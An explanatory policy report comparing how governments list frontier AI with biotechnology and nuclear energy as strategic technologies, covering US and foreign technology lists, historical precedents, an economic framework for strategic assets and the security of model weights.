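# Frontier AI as strategic infrastructure: how governments classify it with biotechnology and nuclear energy, and what follows

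## What it means to call a technology strategic

Governments keep lists of the technologies they think national security depends on. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now appears beside biotechnology and nuclear energy on such lists, including the White House's list of August 2026. Officials still have to decide whether to fund, restrict or guard a listed technology, and the word "strategic" covers all three. Governments made those decisions about nuclear energy and biotechnology decades ago and later had to revise several of them.

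### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that developers build on them. A frontier laboratory is a company or institute that trains such models. The models that qualify change over time, because one that leads the field one year may be ordinary the next, even though its abilities have not changed. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Beijing-based body, also defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold of size or computing power, though it counts leading specialised models as well as general-purpose ones. A definition based on capability does not go out of date, but officials cannot apply it by checking a number, so someone has to test each model and judge whether it qualifies.

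Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The weights are expensive to produce, but they fit in a small file. At two bytes each, 500 billion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Some laboratories keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights so that anyone may download them, which makes the model "open-weight". Nobody can recall the weights after they are published.

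Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. Roughly two of the six operations go into the model's prediction and four into correcting the weights afterwards. Training a 500-billion-weight model on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the model uses all of its weights on every token. Regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is only a proxy for what the finished model can do.

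A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or harmful ones. A centrifuge that enriches uranium for a power station can enrich it for a bomb with more passes. An AI model that finds flaws in software helps engineers repair them and intruders exploit them.

Governments usually regulate dual-use goods through export controls, which require a licence before goods, software or know-how reach foreign countries or persons. These controls can apply even when nothing crosses a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office, US law treats the disclosure as an export, called a deemed export.

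Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act, enacted on 26 October 2001, about six weeks after the 11 September attacks. In the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section, the term covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States that" their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety, or any combination of these. The definition depends on the harm that would follow if a system stopped working, not on how advanced the system is or how dangerous it would be in the wrong hands.

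### Promotion, control and protection

A government that regards frontier AI as an asset to promote wants more of it developed at home, and sooner. It spends money, opens public land and computers to developers, buys their products and relaxes rules that slow them down. For example, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) announced an order that charged the Secretary of Energy with joining the national laboratories' researchers, supercomputers and scientific data into one system for AI-assisted research. A government can also promote its AI abroad. Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* reproduces another 2025 order with that purpose.

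An official who regards the same technology as a hazard to control worries instead about who could do harm with it and how to keep it from them. The official's tools are licences, export bans, tests before release, limits on who may use a model, and secrecy, all of which slow the developer down or lose it customers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, partly takes this approach, since it provides for agencies to identify "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capability exceeds a classified threshold.

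A technology can also be strategic in the sense that it is a system to protect from attack. The danger is that someone will break, disable or rob it, and the remedies are guards, network defence, staff vetting, spare capacity and prompt reporting of incidents. The US relies heavily on cooperation because private firms own much of the infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency coordinates voluntary partnerships across 16 designated sectors. (Whether AI should be its own sector is a question of legal category.) The federal role has recently shrunk. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended some of the mechanisms it had used to coordinate with industry since 2006, and it directed agencies to pass most risk-management functions to the states.

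The same history shows how easily a protective label spreads. After 2001 the department asked states and territories to nominate critical assets, without standard procedures. Its database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks, and the department's inspector general could not be sure that it contained the truly critical ones. Congress and the department tightened the process. According to the Congressional Research Service, a separate priority list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, 88 of them in the top tier, but officials and infrastructure operators still told government auditors that the results were of little use. Officials could repeat the mistake if they add frontier AI to a list of vital things without deciding what would count as its loss.

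The loss of an AI laboratory's facilities or models is a different problem from the loss of service to a hospital, bank or utility that depends on a model. A fence around the data centre helps with the first problem. To cope with the second, a hospital needs another supplier or a way to work without the model. This is closer to what infrastructure specialists call resilience, the ability to keep a function going when some of the assets behind it fail.

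Theft of model weights fits the statutory definition poorly. A thief who copies the weights destroys nothing, and the laboratory's customers may notice no change. But the owner loses exclusive control of the model, which matters to a government that wants a national lead. The theft may also remove the safeguards the owner placed around the model's use, which matters to a government that fears misuse. The reasons for guarding weights therefore have at least as much to do with promoting and controlling the technology as with protecting infrastructure.

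These aims often conflict over a single decision. Suppose an American firm wants to sell advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre. A trade official would consider market share, and a licensing official would consider whether a rival's army might use the computing power. A security official would ask whether the data centre will hold American model weights and who will control access to it. The aims divide differently over publishing model weights, which helps adoption, removes the risk of theft, and lets users keep running their own copy if the developer's service fails, but makes access nearly impossible to control.

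Governments rarely separate the aims when they write policy. One policy sentence in Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register (2026), commits the United States to promoting AI innovation, hardening government and private information systems against outside threats, protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and developing advanced capabilities. A government can coherently want all of these, but the sentence gives no order of priority, which an agency needs when it decides whether to approve the chip sale.

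### How the older technologies came under state management

Nuclear energy began under state ownership. The United States built the first atomic bombs in a secret wartime programme, so by 1945 the government held the knowledge, the plants and the material. Congress created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, to run all of it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The law stressed weapons and secrecy and did not allow private commercial use. In a short history of its field, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls the result a "virtual Government monopoly".

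The monopoly lasted eight years. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 opened the way to commercial nuclear power. It required civilian users of nuclear materials and facilities to hold a licence, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Governing Legislation*. Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission two jobs, to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The two jobs conflicted, because every strict rule burdened the young industry that the commission was supposed to foster. During the 1960s a growing number of critics charged that its rules on radiation, reactor safety, the siting of plants and the environment were too weak, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*. By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. Congress abolished the commission that year. Its development work went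 to a body that is now part of the Department of Energy, and its safety work went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975.

According to Nuclear Regulatory Commission historians, concern grew after the 1970s that terrorists or foreign states might obtain nuclear material, and the new regulator put substantial effort into preventing theft and diversion. The nuclear precedent therefore depends on the year chosen. The 1946 model was state ownership, while the 1954 and 1974 models were private industry under licence. The 1974 split is also a reason not to have the same agency promote and regulate an industry.

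The first restrictions on biotechnology came from scientists. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and in 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments until the risks had been assessed. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They concluded that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched containment to the estimated danger, but that a few experiments should wait.

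The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound institutions that took NIH money for such research, and many private companies followed them voluntarily. An industry grew up during the same period, and Genentech, one of the first firms to make medicines by gene splicing, was founded that year. NIH relaxed the rules in stages as researchers gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen.

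Binding security law came two decades later and was narrower. In 1996 Congress told the health department to list the most dangerous pathogens and toxins and to regulate their transfer between laboratories. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people. Congress responded by barring certain categories of people from possessing the listed agents and, in 2002, by requiring laboratories that hold them to register with the government and submit their staff to security checks. These rules apply to both private and public laboratories, but they cover only a short list of organisms and toxins and leave most of the biotechnology industry to ordinary rules on medicines, food and the environment.

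Frontier AI developed differently from nuclear energy and biotechnology. Public money paid for much of the early academic research, but private firms developed the frontier models with private capital. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Order 14409, likewise attributes the American lead to "our AI industry" and to the government's refusal to burden it with regulation.

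Private ownership of frontier AI changes what a government can do, and how quickly. In 1946 Congress was deciding how much of the government's own nuclear technology to release. In 1976 NIH could attach conditions on recombinant DNA research to its grants, and universities that wanted the grants complied. A frontier AI laboratory owns its model weights, employs its own researchers and does not depend on a science agency for its training runs. To influence what happens to a model, the government has to legislate, use its existing powers over exports or procurement, or persuade the laboratory.

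Persuasion has produced an agreement that faintly resembles Asilomar. On 29 September 2026 the President and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary commitment to internal controls, internal checks on those controls, outside audits and oversight by a committee of each company's board. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that such promises can become binding over time, for instance through contract terms, insurance or later legislation. However, the Asilomar recommendations had the backing of a research funder within about sixteen months, and no funder has comparable power over the AI laboratories.

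### "Super Intelligence" in US documents

On the day of that signing, President Trump also issued Executive Order 14434, which requires US executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory texts, as far as the law permits. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the order in full and explains it as an attempt to improve the technology's poor public image.

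The order's new term, "Super Intelligence", takes the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, that definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. It therefore includes a bank's fraud filter as well as a frontier model. The term is easy to misread because "superintelligence" in the academic literature usually means a system far beyond the best human minds in almost every field, whereas a US agency that writes "SI" may mean any AI.

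The order does not amend any statute or place any duty on private parties, as Arnold & Porter note, and agencies need not reword earlier regulations, presidential actions, contracts or grants. Order 14409 still uses the term "artificial intelligence", so anyone searching federal documents will need both terms.

The order could also lead to a change of substance. It gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence" and any matching amendments to existing laws. It did not require him to publish the proposal, and only Congress can enact one. A broader or narrower definition would change the scope of every law, grant programme and contract clause that relies on the current wording. Trump has also said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies with publicly traded shares, will make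 the new term mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details, and a binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge.

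## Which governments group AI with biotechnology and nuclear energy, and why

The White House issued its current list of strategic technologies on 17 August 2026, six weeks before the order on vocabulary, so the list still uses the term "artificial intelligence". The list is an appendix to the *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) must send to Congress after each new National Security Strategy. No administration had published a document under that title since 1995 (Willrich, 2026, *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*).

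Other governments also keep lists, most of which include AI, biotechnology and nuclear energy. Their reasons differ, and so does the legal force of a listing, which ranges from almost none to letting the government block the sale of a company.

### The three US entries

The appendix lists 14 areas of "critical and emerging technologies". A technology qualifies if it is, or could become, critically important to national security. The White House gives a non-exhaustive list of subfields for each area.

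The entry for AI and autonomy has 12 subfields, including foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. The others include robotics, swarms, autonomous vehicles and vessels, autonomous command and control, methods for understanding and controlling a model's behaviour, and defences against attacks on AI systems. The entry does not separate frontier AI from the rest of the field or set a threshold of training compute or capability, so the software that lets a warehouse robot recognise a box falls under the same heading as the strongest language model.

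The list also mentions AI under materials, computing, chips and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity entry includes "AI-enabled and autonomous cyber capabilities", which is the part of the list closest to Order 14409. An official who reads only the AI entry will miss it.

Biotechnology's six subfields cover the synthesis and editing of genetic material, protein design, engineered cells and viruses, new treatments, materials that join living and non-living parts, biomanufacturing (using organisms to make products such as chemicals and medicines), and technologies that interact with the nervous system.

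The nuclear energy category covers four areas: advanced fission reactors, fusion, nuclear power and propulsion in space, and materials that withstand heat and radiation. The strategy discusses nuclear weapons separately, as deterrent forces that the United States must keep credible and able to survive an attack. Listing AI beside nuclear energy is therefore not evidence that the US government regards AI as comparable to nuclear weapons.

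### Why each technology is on the US list

Breaking Defense's *New White House strategy clarifies military tech priorities* (2026) divides the strategy's priorities into four tiers. The first covers undersea warfare, space, and AI with autonomy. The second covers air power, long-range strike, and the networks that direct forces. The third lists 12 enabling technologies, and the fourth lists fields that might transform security later. AI appears in three tiers, while nuclear energy and biotechnology appear in one each.

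AI is in the top tier because of its use in war. The White House seeks "competitive advantage" in military and other security applications of AI, but "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space. Breaking Defense points out this difference, which the White House does not explain. In the lowest tier, the concern is artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI able to match people at most intellectual work. The White House expects it to bring new opportunities and threats, and concludes that the United States should lead the field so that no breakthrough takes it by surprise. This approach addresses the risk of a rival succeeding first but does not address the risk of an accident at home.

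Biotechnology is not among the 12 enabling technologies, but the White House includes it because leadership in the field should help the country counter biological weapons. The White House also expects new applications to human health and performance to shift the balance between competitors, and fears that an adversary could engineer new weapons. Other proposed uses are more routine, such as bringing supply chains home through biomanufacturing.

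The strategy also presents the ban on biological weapons as a case in which mutual restraint denied rivals an advantage and saved money. The White House does not name any use of AI for similar treatment, but it leaves the possibility open by promising regular assessments of where restraint would serve American interests.

Nuclear energy is on the list because it serves other goals. It is one of the 12 technologies that should support military strength, and the White House also proposes small local grids with advanced reactors to make the energy supply more resilient.

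The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), the parent document of the 2026 strategy, groups the technologies differently. It lists AI, biotechnology and quantum computing as the fields in which American technology and standards should "drive the world forward". A passage on military research lists undersea, space and "nuclear" as existing strengths, then adds AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems as fields that will decide future military power, along with the energy to run them. A passage on energy groups nuclear power with oil, gas and coal, and says that cheap energy will, among other benefits, help the country keep its advantage in AI. The 2026 strategy attributes its top three priorities to the 2025 document, although Breaking Defense finds no such clear ranking there.

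The list mainly affects research funding. According to MeriTalk, OSTP director Michael Kratsios said the aim was to focus more American research on military capabilities, homeland defence and economic security. The White House tells agencies to keep a "dedicated focus" on leadership in the listed areas. For early and middle stages of development, it asks them to form partnerships with private firms, especially in AI, quantum, nuclear, biotechnology and space. For later stages, it wants the government to rely more on private firms and often act as their customer.

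The listing does not itself require licences or ban sales. OSTP and the National Security Council will coordinate more detailed plans for the listed technologies, but the strategy sets no deadline for them, according to MeriTalk.

### What changed from the 2024 list

The previous list, from February 2024, had 18 areas, which the University of Missouri System's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List* reproduces with their subfields. The White House reduced these to 14 by merging AI with autonomous systems and robotics, merging manufacturing with engineering materials, and removing two areas. These were gas turbine engines and human-machine interfaces, though neurotechnologies remain on the list under biotechnology and brain-computer interfaces now come under computing.

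Nuclear energy gained the most from the revision. In 2024, reactors and fusion were two of ten subfields under "Clean Energy Generation and Storage", alongside renewables, batteries, grid technology and carbon management. The 2026 list gives nuclear energy its own area, as the 2022 list did for advanced nuclear energy. It also adds space reactors and heat-resistant materials, and drops the rest of the clean energy entry. The 2025 National Security Strategy rejects "Net Zero" policies and calls for dominance in oil, gas, coal and nuclear power, which suggests that energy policy drove the change more than new developments in reactors did.

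The AI entry now lists current research topics instead of textbook terms. It adds multi-agent systems and continual learning (systems that go on learning after initial training), and no longer lists machine learning, deep learning and reinforcement learning separately. A subfield for "AI safety, trust, security, and responsible use" was replaced by interpretability and control, and by robustness and security. "AI assurance and assessment techniques" has no direct replacement, even though the government has to assess models under Order 14409.

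The 2026 list also omits open-weight AI. According to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026), Patrick Tucker of Nextgov called this a huge oversight and argued that the strategy sides with a handful of well-connected companies. But The Next Web also notes that the subfields are only illustrations and that a detailed AI plan is still to come. The 2024 list had no open-weight subfield either. Both lists sort technologies mainly by what they do, whereas open release is a choice about how to distribute a model.

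The omission still leaves agencies without guidance on an important issue. The Next Web cites Michael Schiffer, a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, as saying that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models.

### The lists of other governments

Broad lists elsewhere also tend to include all three technologies, though nuclear energy often appears under a wider heading or in another part of the document.

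| Government and list | AI | Biotechnology | Nuclear energy | Effect of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, critical and emerging technologies (2026) | AI and autonomy | Biotechnology | Nuclear energy | Guides federal research and its funding |
| China, Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 | AI | Life sciences and biotechnology | Fusion under frontier science, fission under energy infrastructure | Guides state planning and research programmes |
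| European Union, critical technology areas (2023) | Artificial intelligence technologies | Biotechnologies | Part of energy technologies | Recommends joint risk assessments, without binding force |
| United Kingdom, notifiable acquisitions (in force since 2022) | Artificial intelligence | Synthetic biology | Civil nuclear | Buyers of companies in scope need approval before completion |
| United Kingdom, frontier technologies (2025) | AI | Engineering biology | Absent | Sets priorities for public investment |
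| Japan, areas for specified critical technologies (2022) | AI and machine learning | Biotechnology | No area of its own | Directs state research funding |
| South Korea, national strategic technologies (2022) | AI | Advanced biotechnology | Next-generation nuclear power | Gives priority in state research support |

China's legislature passed its five-year plan on 12 March 2026. In Euclera's unofficial English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, a section on strategic frontiers groups AI with quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. In the same section, the government promises a national list of critical and emerging technologies, so China may soon have a closer equivalent of the American list. The White House puts fusion and conventional nuclear power under one heading, but the Chinese plan lists fusion among frontier research projects and conventional nuclear power under infrastructure,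 with a target of about 110 gigawatts in operation.

Accounts differ on how much urgency China's plan gives to AI. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to help the country lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. In Euclera's version, the passage on "unconventional measures" covers priorities such as chips, machine tools, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, but does not name AI, which comes in the next section. The two accounts are still fairly close, because AI developers need the chips and the software.

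The plan also sets binding headline targets for areas such as grain, schooling, energy and pollution, but its target of more than 7% annual growth in research spending is only "anticipatory".

The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas* (2023) lists ten technology areas. Its energy entry groups nuclear reactors, fusion and enrichment with hydrogen, solar power and batteries. Because it includes enrichment, the European entry is more closely related to weapons than the American one.

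In its recommendation, the European Commission named advanced chips, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnologies, but not energy, as the areas most likely to present sensitive and immediate risks of technology leakage. It asked member states to assess the risks in these four areas with it by the end of 2023. National Law Review's *EC Recommends Carrying Out Risk Assessment on Biotechnologies* (2023) quotes the Commission's caution that nobody could anticipate the results or any follow-up measures. In January 2025 the Commission asked member states, in another non-binding recommendation, to review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technologies, but not biotechnology.

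The British rules on acquisitions have the most direct legal effect. The UK government defines seventeen sensitive areas in regulations, including AI and civil nuclear. A law firm's survey, Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), confirms that synthetic biology is another. The duty falls on buyers of companies and does not restrict research or the use of a model.

A listing in the UK has consequences, so its wording matters more than in the American case. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), a response to a public consultation, sets out plans for a narrower definition of AI. The definition would generally still cover companies that create or modify AI systems, but would no longer cover most companies that only use them. Some respondents asked for a computing-power threshold,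 but the announced changes do not include one. The government said in March 2026 that it would put the necessary legislation to Parliament later that year.

Britain uses a different list for spending. The UK government's *Frontier technologies* has six entries: AI, engineering biology, quantum technologies, semiconductors, cyber security and advanced connectivity. Civil nuclear power is not among the digital and technology fields this list promotes, although the government considers it sensitive enough to check who buys into it. Britain therefore groups AI with nuclear energy when it screens investment, but not when it chooses which technologies to promote.

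Under its Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, Japan named 20 areas from which it selects technologies for publicly funded research. The list has separate areas for AI and biotechnology and one for advanced energy and energy storage, but none for nuclear power. South Korea chose 12 national strategic technologies the same year, including next-generation nuclear power. Of the foreign lists in the table, South Korea's is the closest to the American grouping, because both countries list the three technologies separately and use their lists to steer research.

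A list of 10 or 20 areas can include almost any advanced technology. Short lists better show which technologies officials associate with AI, and all of them include quantum technology. It appears with AI in the European group of four, the British list of six, China's section on strategic frontiers and the three fields that the White House calls potentially transformative. The European and British lists also include semiconductors. When the White House discusses limits on American investment abroad, it names AI, quantum systems, semiconductors, supercomputers and hypersonics, but not biotechnology or nuclear energy.

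Nuclear energy reappears beside AI in public research funding and in technology agreements with allies. Governments probably had less need to add it to their new lists of leakage risks because they already had strict controls on nuclear technology.

### The reasons compared

Governments give four main reasons for listing these technologies: military advantage, dependence on other countries, economic growth and catastrophic misuse. Most give more than one, and a published reason may not be the one that mattered most inside the government.

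The United States puts the most weight on military advantage. The White House limits the 2026 strategy to competition that bears on military capability, homeland defence and other direct security concerns, and it places AI in the top tier on those grounds. The European Commission chose technologies partly on the risk that other states would turn civilian advances to military use. The Chinese plan's section on AI and other frontier technologies gives no military reason, but this is weak evidence about Beijing's intentions, because a government would not explain its weapons programme in an economic plan. The White House also accuses China of a strategy that directs private commercial activity towards state and military ends.

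China emphasises reducing its dependence on other countries. The part of its plan that covers AI, fusion and biotechnology has technological self-reliance in its title, and the International Energy Agency's summary, *15th Five Year Plan* (2026), also identifies reduced dependency as an aim. Other governments share the concern. The 2025 US strategy says the country must never depend on an outside power for core components of its defence or economy, and British officials write of "technological sovereignty". Under Japan's legal definition, a technology can qualify if the nation's safety would suffer if outsiders misused it or cut off goods and services that rely on it.

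Britain puts the most emphasis on economic growth. Its government chose six frontier technologies for their growth potential, and it supports the case for AI with figures on revenue, jobs and more than £44 billion of private investment since July 2024. China seeks both growth and self-reliance, and its plan treats biomanufacturing, fusion power and "embodied" AI (AI in robots and other machines) as industries of the future. Under South Korea's law, a strategic technology must be important to diplomacy and security and have a large effect on the economy.

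Catastrophic misuse features much less in these lists than in public debate about AI. The White House raises it clearly for biotechnology, where it fears engineered weapons, but for AI it mentions only unspecified new threats from general intelligence. The European Commission has a criterion for misuse, but Engineers Ireland's *EU recommends risk assessments for four critical tech areas* describes it as the risk that someone uses a technology to violate human rights and restrict fundamental freedoms, which suggests surveillance more than mass casualties. The British list of frontier technologies presents AI as an opportunity, with a "pro-innovation" approach to its regulation.

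An official worried mainly about malicious use of frontier models will therefore find little support in the technology lists. In the United States, that official would have to rely on other instruments, such as the provisions on covered frontier models in Order 14409.

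## Testing whether AI belongs in the group

The White House's standard for its list, critical importance to national security, is hard to apply because so many things are important. American officials had the same trouble during the rivalry with Japan in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when government bodies, academics and industry groups published dozens of lists of critical technologies. The main federal panel gave no criteria and left the choice to 13 people from government and industry. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, reviewed these lists and found that their compilers had mostly asked how useful a technology was rather than whether it needed more government attention.

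### Ding and Dafoe's criteria

Ding and Dafoe, two political scientists, propose a rough formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the economic or military usefulness of a good or technology. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those making the decision, so companies or single branches of the armed forces make poor choices for the country without government intervention. Nationalization is the extent to which the cost or benefit falls on one country and not on its rivals. The term does not refer to state ownership here.

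Because the three factors multiply, a score near zero on any of them brings the overall score near zero, however high the others are. Infantry units cannot do without the M240 machine gun, but most countries can easily make or buy one, so it needs no special attention from the top of government. Nobody could easily build a competitor to ITER, the 35-nation fusion project, but it also fails the test because whatever it discovers will spread to all its members.

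An externality can arise in three ways, which Ding and Dafoe call strategic logics. Under the cumulative logic, early leaders extend their lead because experience and scale make the next product easier to make. In their example, Chinese aircraft engine firms still lagged behind after years of state support. Under the infrastructure logic, a technology improves the whole economy or the whole military, and whoever pays for it captures only part of the gain. Germany had better radar than Britain in the 1930s, but its navy did not tell its air force about it. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off. The dependency logic applies when there are few suppliers and poor substitutes. In the First World War, Britain's blockade cut Germany off from Chile, which produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, an ingredient of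 explosives.

Ding and Dafoe offer the formula, which has no units, as a way to diagnose a case rather than calculate a score. Their history of the rivalry with Japan illustrates the method but does not prove that governments using it would do better.

### Applying the criteria

Reactors fit the cumulative logic. The two newest American ones, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion and entered service about seven years late, partly because the country had few crews and suppliers with recent experience. Reactor fuel raises a problem of dependency at the enrichment stage. Uranium ore turned out to be plentiful and widespread, as Ding and Dafoe note, but enrichment plants are much scarcer. Russia had around two-fifths of the world's enrichment capacity when Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024, and the law allowed waivers until 2028 to give American power companies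 time to find other suppliers.

Ding and Dafoe say even nuclear weapons may score low on the formula, because governments have already taken charge of their costs and benefits. The formula measures how much more attention a technology needs from the state, not how dangerous it is.

Whether biotechnology qualifies depends on the technique. Ding and Dafoe give gene splicing the top rating from 1980 onwards under the infrastructure logic, because many industries can use it. Basic medical discoveries, however, soon reach rivals too. The American lists of the Japanese period treated biotechnology as a single, mostly medical industry. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, thought private efforts in medicine were going well and recommended that Congress consider moving some federal money from basic biomedical research to farming, chemicals and waste management.

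AI also needs to be assessed in parts. Ding and Dafoe assessed the field as a whole in 2020 and thought the infrastructure logic mattered most, because AI could improve many industries. They assessed chips separately and found that all three logics applied. Few companies can afford to make advanced chips, better chips improve a wide range of other products, and a small group of factories supplies both weapons makers and civilian industry. These logics can conflict. American firms had about half the world market for chipmaking equipment at the time. If the United States withheld the equipment from China, it would exploit China's dependence, but European and Japanese competitors could take the lost sales and grow stronger.

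Model weights are strategic under the formula only while they are exclusive. A laboratory that loses its weights to a foreign government suffers a commercial loss but does not bear the harm to its country's lead, so it will probably spend too little on guarding them. That harm is a rivalrous externality. If the laboratory publishes the weights, the model remains just as useful, but every country has it and the nationalization factor falls towards zero. Ding and Dafoe give publications in basic science the same profile. A lead of only a few months would also lower the nationalization factor, but more slowly.

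Dependency on AI services is a greater concern for a country whose hospitals and banks rely on a foreign laboratory than for the United States, but a domestic supplier can fail too. In 1988 the American company Avtex, the only producer of rayon fibres that missile and rocket makers needed, announced that it was closing. Approving a replacement would have taken longer than the remaining stock would last. Officials can likewise ask how long switching from an AI service would take and what would keep the work going in the meantime.

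The formula has a serious gap in how it treats catastrophe. If an engineered virus or an AI accident would hurt every country equally, the harm is not rivalrous, and the technology scores near zero. Ding and Dafoe accept that governments may still have good reason to attend to technologies whose benefits all countries share, and the same must hold for shared dangers. The formula helps officials decide what to promote and which supplies to secure, but to decide what to control, they also need to look at how each technology could do harm and where anyone could stop it.

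### The three technologies property by property

| Property | Nuclear technology | Biotechnology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Weaker: samples, made-to-order DNA, laboratory skill | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| Ease of copying | Each bomb needs new material | Organisms reproduce, given skill and equipment | Perfect copies of weights within hours |
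| Detectability | Large plants, radiation, gaps in material accounts | Harmful work can look like ordinary research | Large data centres are visible, copied files are not |
| Who owns the expertise | Governments and licensed companies | Universities, companies and public laboratories | Mostly private laboratories |
| Breadth of civilian use | Electricity, medicine, propulsion | Medicine, farming, chemicals, materials | Most work done with a computer |
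| Speed of change | Decades for a new reactor type | Years | Months for new models, longer for adoption |
| Worst plausible harm | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | Disputed: from major cyberattacks to loss of human control |

The last two rows are the most contested. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Mounk, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan predicts effects on the scale of electricity, but over decades, because companies have to reorganise their work around the technology. His prediction is a reasonable guide for officials planning for jobs or productivity, but it is less useful for planning against an attacker, who can use a new model on the day it comes out.

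No AI system has caused a disaster comparable to the nuclear destruction of two cities or the pandemics that have killed millions. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends examining the steps that would lead to a catastrophe instead of estimating its overall probability. Its writers, who have long worked on public fears about nuclear power, are sceptical of claims that AI agents act of their own volition, but add that software does not need to be autonomous to do terrible damage.

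### Copying uranium and copying weights

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, that means an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. At 90% enrichment, this is about 28 kg of metal with a volume of about one and a half litres, which a thief could carry in a rucksack.

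The difficult part is producing the highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.71% uranium-235. If a plant's waste still contains 0.3%, each kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% requires (90 − 0.3) ÷ (0.71 − 0.3), or about 219, kilograms of natural uranium. One significant quantity therefore takes about six tonnes, and a second takes the same amount of natural uranium and enrichment work.

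A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief could transfer it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about 4.4 hours. Engineers often shrink the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, which cuts the transfer to 67 minutes. The thief can then make more copies for almost nothing.

Inspectors can control uranium through accounting. They weigh it, take samples, seal containers and compare the results with the plant's records, so a large enough theft shows up as missing material. If police recover all of the stolen uranium, the danger is over. A thief who copies a laboratory's model files leaves the originals in place, and nobody who seizes a stolen copy can be sure it was the only one. Controls on files therefore have to work before the copy leaves. They can limit who opens the files and how fast data leaves the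 building. Capping the outgoing connection at 10 megabits per second would make the 2-terabyte transfer take about 18 and a half days, which gives the laboratory a much better chance of noticing.

Chips restore some of the physical bottleneck, because model weights can't run without hardware. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They point out that chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to manufacture, and that officials can count and track them. They also cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used on a model and its results on standard tests.

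The bottleneck is tighter for some uses of AI than for others. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can hold the weights of the 2-terabyte model. A thief would need a few more for the calculations, which makes four or five servers in all. Training a model half that size can take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the developer needs about 19,000 chips for 90 days. Chip controls can therefore do a lot to stop a rival from training a frontier model or serving one to millions of people. They can do much less to stop someone who has stolen a model from running one copy.

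Computing power will probably also become less of a bottleneck. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same AI performance with fewer operations, whereas the energy in a kilogram of uranium-235 is fixed.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

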